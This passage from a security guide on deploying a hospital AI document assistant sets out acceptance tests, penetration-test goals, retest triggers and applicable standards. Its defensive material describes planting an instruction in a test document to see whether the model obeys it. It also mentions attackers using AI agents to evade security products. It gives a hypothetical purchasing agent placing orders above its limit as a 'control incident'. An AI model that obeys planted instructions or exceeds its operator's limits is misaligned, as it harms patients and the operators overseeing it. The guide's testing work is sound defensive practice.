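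LiteLLM's *MCP Deployment Guide* warns about the "open-port problem", in which an operator who opens the gateway to the internet so that desktop programs can reach its tools also exposes its model functions. The guide suggests running separate gateways for tools and models, or blocking outside requests to the chat function. Separate gateways could have kept the model keys off the exposed machine. Blocking only the chat function would have left the test functions open, so this intrusion could still have happened.

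Kestra's *Docker CLI* already warned of the socket's danger, stating that anyone who uses Kestra's Docker tasks inherits the permissions of the container software. The warning is useful only if the person who writes the jobs passes it on to the person who sets up the machine. RAGFlow's developer could have pointed out that any code running inside the application can read a key as an administrator enters it. No update will remove this risk, because it follows from how the program works, so the hospital would have to give such a system its own provider key with a low spending limit.

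## Checking that the deployment is secure enough to go live

A warning in a threat model helps only if someone acts on it and confirms that the action worked. The hospital now has firewall rules, keys, permissions and a disconnection procedure. A mistake in any of them could go unnoticed because the assistant would still answer questions. The informatics team can run acceptance tests to look for mistakes, agreeing beforehand what counts as a pass. The person accountable for the assistant's security then uses the results to decide whether staff may start using it.

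### Tests with a pass or fail result

The team should run these tests while the database contains only made-up documents, so that a failure exposes no real ones. It should repeat the scans on the day the assistant opens to staff, because opening it changes addresses and firewall rules. The time limits are examples.

| Test | Pass | Evidence to keep | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every port on the hospital's public IPv4 and IPv6 addresses from outside | No AI component answers | Scan results, time, and the addresses scanned | Whether the list of addresses was complete |
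| Scan the AI servers from a ward computer | Only the reverse proxy answers | Scan results and the firewall's log of blocked attempts | What machines on other internal networks can reach |
| Call every endpoint without credentials | All refuse, except the login page | Software version, list of endpoints and each reply | Whether there are undocumented endpoints or ways around the login check |
| Try default and example keys | All fail | The keys tried and each reply | Whether someone has leaked a real key |
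| Connect from each AI server to an unlisted outside address | The connection fails and the firewall logs it | The command, machine, time and log entry | Whether data could leave through a permitted destination |
| Revoke an account that has an open session | The session stops working within 60 seconds | Times of the revocation, last success and first refusal | Whether a thief has a second account or key |
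| Rehearse the disconnection procedure | The responder completes every step within 15 minutes | A timed record of each step | Whether anyone would notice a real intrusion |
| Restore the assistant from backup on a clean machine | It works within a day and the file hashes match | Duration, hashes and answers to test questions | Whether the backup dates from before an intrusion |

A scan may find nothing because the ports are closed or because the scanner isn't working. To tell the difference, the team can briefly open a harmless test page on a public address and check that the scan finds it. The command used for the outbound test should also succeed with a permitted destination. Otherwise, a failure caused by a mistyped address could count as a pass.

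The team has to test the inference server's login from a machine that the firewall allows to connect, in this case the gateway's. A blocked connection from a ward computer confirms the firewall rule but doesn't test the login. The team should send properly formed requests, because a server may reject a malformed one before it checks the caller's credentials. Some endpoints halt the model or replace its weights, so the team should test those on a spare copy.

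The time limit for revocation matters because a thief can use a script to ask questions. At two questions a second, the script could send 120 in 60 seconds and 1,800 in 15 minutes, unless the application limits requests. The team should also measure how long a cancelled gateway key keeps working, since a program may cache the result of an earlier check that the key was valid.

The original machines should be off during the restore test. Otherwise, the restored copy may get a password or decryption key from a server that a real disaster would have destroyed. The team should also try to delete a backup from an ordinary administrator's account, and the attempt should fail. Restoring an older model won't always remove a weakness. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions may have the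 same one.

Tests of the model's behaviour are less conclusive, because the same input can produce different answers. Suppose the team plants an instruction in a test document telling the model to end its answer with the word "heron", then asks 60 questions that retrieve the document. If the model never follows the instruction, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker would word the instruction more cleverly. The team should therefore also assume that an attacker's instruction will succeed and check what the model could do then.

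The alarms also need testing. NIST, NSA and CISA include validating monitors among their practices for AI agents. The hospital could start a shell on the gateway one night, with the accountable person's approval but without telling the on-call responder, and record how long the responder takes to react. Passing this test doesn't show that the monitoring software would recognise new malware. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways to evade them.

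The hospital shouldn't launch the assistant if a stranger can reach a component, an endpoint works without a login, a default key still works, or the responder can't disconnect the system. A slow restore is less serious here because staff can still search the file share. The accountable person could accept that failure in writing until a set date.

### What an outside penetration test adds

In a penetration test, the organisation hires people to try to break in. The acceptance tests check each control separately, while a penetration tester looks for weaknesses that can be combined, such as the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. NSA and its partners recommend outside experts because they may find what internal staff overlooked. The agencies also recommend testing "ready-to-deploy" systems. If the hospital tested an early version and then changed the firewall, the results might no longer apply.

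A contract to "test the AI" could produce a week of attempts to make the chatbot say something offensive. The hospital should instead give the testers goals that match its threat model:

- obtain the outside provider's key
- read a document that isn't in the index
- change the assistant's advice on infection control
- get from an AI server to the patient records system.

The testers should start with a ward computer and an ordinary nurse's login, even though this may make the test easier. Testers who start outside may spend all their paid time on the hospital's outer firewall and learn nothing about the AI system. If the budget allows, the hospital can add a shorter test from the internet.

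The test should cover the whole route from the file share to the model's answer, including the indexing job, the gateway and the management interfaces. The testers need the outside provider's permission before they test anything on its systems. The hospital should agree with the testers on hours for tests that could stop the assistant, give them a number to call, and require them to stop testing if they find real patient details.

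On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which concentrates on AI agents and is open for comments until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, so the hospital and the testers can use it to agree on what the test includes. The hospital should add its own network to the test, since the catalogue is limited to machine learning.

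The testers shouldn't belong to the team that built or runs the system. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends this independence, along with follow-up assessments to confirm that fixes worked. The guidelines are for model developers, but both points apply equally to a deployer. The hospital should include a retest in the original contract, because it may struggle to get the money for one later.

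A penetration test that finds a way in gives the hospital a definite fault to fix. But a test lasts only a few days and depends on the testers' skill, so a more patient attacker might still succeed where the testers failed.

### How a complete checklist can describe an open system

A checklist usually records whether a control exists, not whether it works. An administrator could truthfully tick "firewall enabled" on a machine where Docker routes traffic around the firewall, or "API key set" on a vLLM server that still answers some requests without the key. On an old version of GPUStack, they could tick "reverse proxy installed" when the proxy was what gave strangers administrator rights.

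Checklists also miss anything that nobody listed. A researcher may have set up a second inference server under a desk, or the team may have forgotten a test copy of the document database. The team should scan whole address ranges, including those where it expects to find nothing, and compare the results with its inventory.

A list made for AI systems can also leave out ordinary security. Megas and colleagues, in a draft that applies NIST's general security framework to AI, rate authentication of users and services priority 3 for securing AI systems and comment that standard practices apply. NIST (2026) explains that 1 means high priority, 2 moderate and 3 "foundational", and that organisations may adjust these ratings, but a reader could easily take 3 to mean unimportant. A team that worked only on the items rated 1 could give its AI system a unique identity and detailed logs and still leave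 a server open to anyone.

Checklists still help staff remember what to do. The hospital can make its checklist more reliable by replacing each tick with a test result, the date, the software version and the name of the person who ran the test.

### Changes that call for a new check

A test result applies to the system as it was that day. The team doesn't have to repeat everything after each change, but it should decide beforehand which tests go with which changes:

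| Change | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | File checks, questions with known answers, planted instructions | The model may answer differently or obey instructions that the old one ignored |
| New version of the server software | Endpoint calls, default keys, both scans | An update can add endpoints or change the address the server listens on |
| New tool for an agent | Forbidden calls, spending limits, outbound connections | The agent can now cause a different kind of harm |
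| New data source | Check who may read each document; planted instructions | Outsiders may be able to write to the source |
| New supplier | Review its threat model; test its keys, access and connections | Another organisation now has a route into the system |
| Revised threat model | Every test that relied on a changed assumption | An earlier pass may no longer mean anything |
| Security incident | Tests of the failed control and of containment | The repair may not work |

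The NSA and its partners call for a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before an organisation redeploys a new model version. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposes scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts machine failures, and NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could greatly alter how such a model behaves. The same caution makes sense for the hospital's language model, because editing one sentence of its standing instructions could change its answers.

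An incident can happen without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA call it a "control incident" when an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and that gets around the operator's limits. If the hospital's purchasing agent found a way to place orders above its limit, the team should repeat the agent's tests even if every order was sensible.

Some faults appear without any planned change, such as when someone opens a port to fix a problem and forgets to close it. The team can run the scans and the outbound test automatically every night, because they take little effort once written. The team can repeat the full set of checks once a year. NSA and its partners also recommend ongoing checks for signs of intrusion on all devices that administrators use or that run critical services.

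In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and said the proof supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. A simpler reason for the hospital to keep testing is that its software, staff and suppliers will change.

### What standards and laws require as of late 2026

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Some American documents have therefore been renamed, such as NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which is now the Cyber SI Profile. Earlier documents keep their old titles.

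| Document | Status | Addressed to | Boundaries, authentication and threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 | Voluntary; published December 2025 | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Covers account and device security and supply-chain risk |
| NIST's control overlays | In development; one outline, for predictive AI | Organisations that use or develop AI and already have a security programme | Proposes controls against data theft, separate identities for services, and threat modelling by developers |
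| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | Any organisation that uses or develops AI | Limits on AI systems' network access; unique identities; checks on suppliers |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary; published 2025 | Developers, system operators and those who control data | Access controls, separate environments and threat modelling |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard based on the UK code | Much the same groups | Much the same measures |
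| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but the main duties start later | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resistance to outsiders who exploit weaknesses; no specific network or login design |

A hospital is critical infrastructure, so CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals fit it. CISA describes them as measurable actions for reaching a "foundational level of cybersecurity". They are voluntary and cover industrial equipment as well as ordinary IT, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*. ExecutiveGov lists data protection, vulnerability management, and incident response and recovery among the subjects they cover. The goals are general, so the hospital still needs its own tests for planted instructions and altered model files.

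An overlay adapts NIST's large catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST planned to publish a full draft of the first overlay by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, its project page still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. A later volume on generative AI would cover the hospital's assistant. The outline also assumes that an organisation already has the controls NIST recommends for moderate-impact systems, but many small organisations don't have them.

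The profile may also change. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists its status as "Reviewing Comments", after three public working sessions in April and May. A deployer can use the draft to look for gaps, but shouldn't write its item numbers into a long-term contract.

The UK code is the most useful of these documents for dividing work between a developer and a deployer. ETSI, a European standards body, has turned it into a standard that a buyer can cite in a contract.

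Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. This duty falls on providers, while deployers have separate duties, such as following the provider's instructions and keeping logs. Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Deployers should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

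The hospital's document assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be. A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on the system or substantially modifying it.

None of these documents currently requires the hospital to run the acceptance tests, though data protection law, health regulations or its insurer might require some of them. The hospital should run them anyway, because otherwise it would have little evidence that its controls work.

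### An order of work for a small organisation

Suppose a clinic with 20 staff wants a similar assistant, and its only IT administrator works two days a week. The clinic can't do everything in the hospital's plan. A sensible order would be:

1. Close every route from the internet to the AI servers, then scan from outside. This takes little time and would have blocked the suspected entry in all three of Microsoft's cases.
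2. Replace default keys, turn on every login, and give administrators security keys. Stolen passwords were reportedly enough in GAO's February example.
3. Set a spending limit with any outside model provider. It takes minutes and caps the bill if someone steals the key.
4. Block outbound connections except to listed destinations. This takes longer because the administrator has to discover what the system needs, but it can limit the damage from a new flaw or a malicious update.
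5. Follow the developers' security warnings and install urgent fixes. This is essential but never finished, so the earlier steps have to protect the clinic while the administrator is away.
6. Make a backup, restore it once, and show two other people how to turn the system off. They may need to do so on a day when the administrator isn't there.
7. Send logs to another machine and set a few reliable alarms. Detailed monitoring comes late because nobody at the clinic has time to read it.
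8. Pay for a penetration test. Before the other steps, the testers would mostly report faults that the clinic could have found itself.

The clinic should ask for the developer's threat model on the first day, since the reply may take weeks. The clinic can leave out confidential computing, attribute-based access control and AI agents. Nobody has measured how much each step reduces the risk, so this order is a judgement based on cost and how known attacks worked. A clinic that already keeps patient details in the system should move backups and logs earlier in this order.

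The clinic may be better off using a hosted service, where the provider secures the servers and installs the patches. Attackers tried to exploit one new flaw in AI software less than four hours after a public warning, and the clinic's administrator might not be back for five days. Hosting may also cost less. If staff ask 200 questions a day at one cent each, the clinic pays about 730 dollars a year. If maintaining its own system takes the administrator one day a month at 400 dollars a day, the labor costs 4,800 dollars a year, before any hardware.

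But a hosted service sends the clinic's questions and documents to another company, which may be a more attractive target for attackers. The NEAR AI intrusion shows that a provider can lose customers' data too. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to check who owns the data and what the provider may do with it before using such a service. They also give monitoring of outside providers their highest priority.

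The clinic would still have to secure its own accounts, computers and provider keys. It would need the provider's security instructions for this, since the 2024 guidance doesn't cover hosted services.

The clinic should run its own system only if somebody can install an urgent fix or turn the system off within a day, including during holidays. If nobody can, and the clinic isn't allowed to send its data to a provider, it should use an ordinary document search instead.
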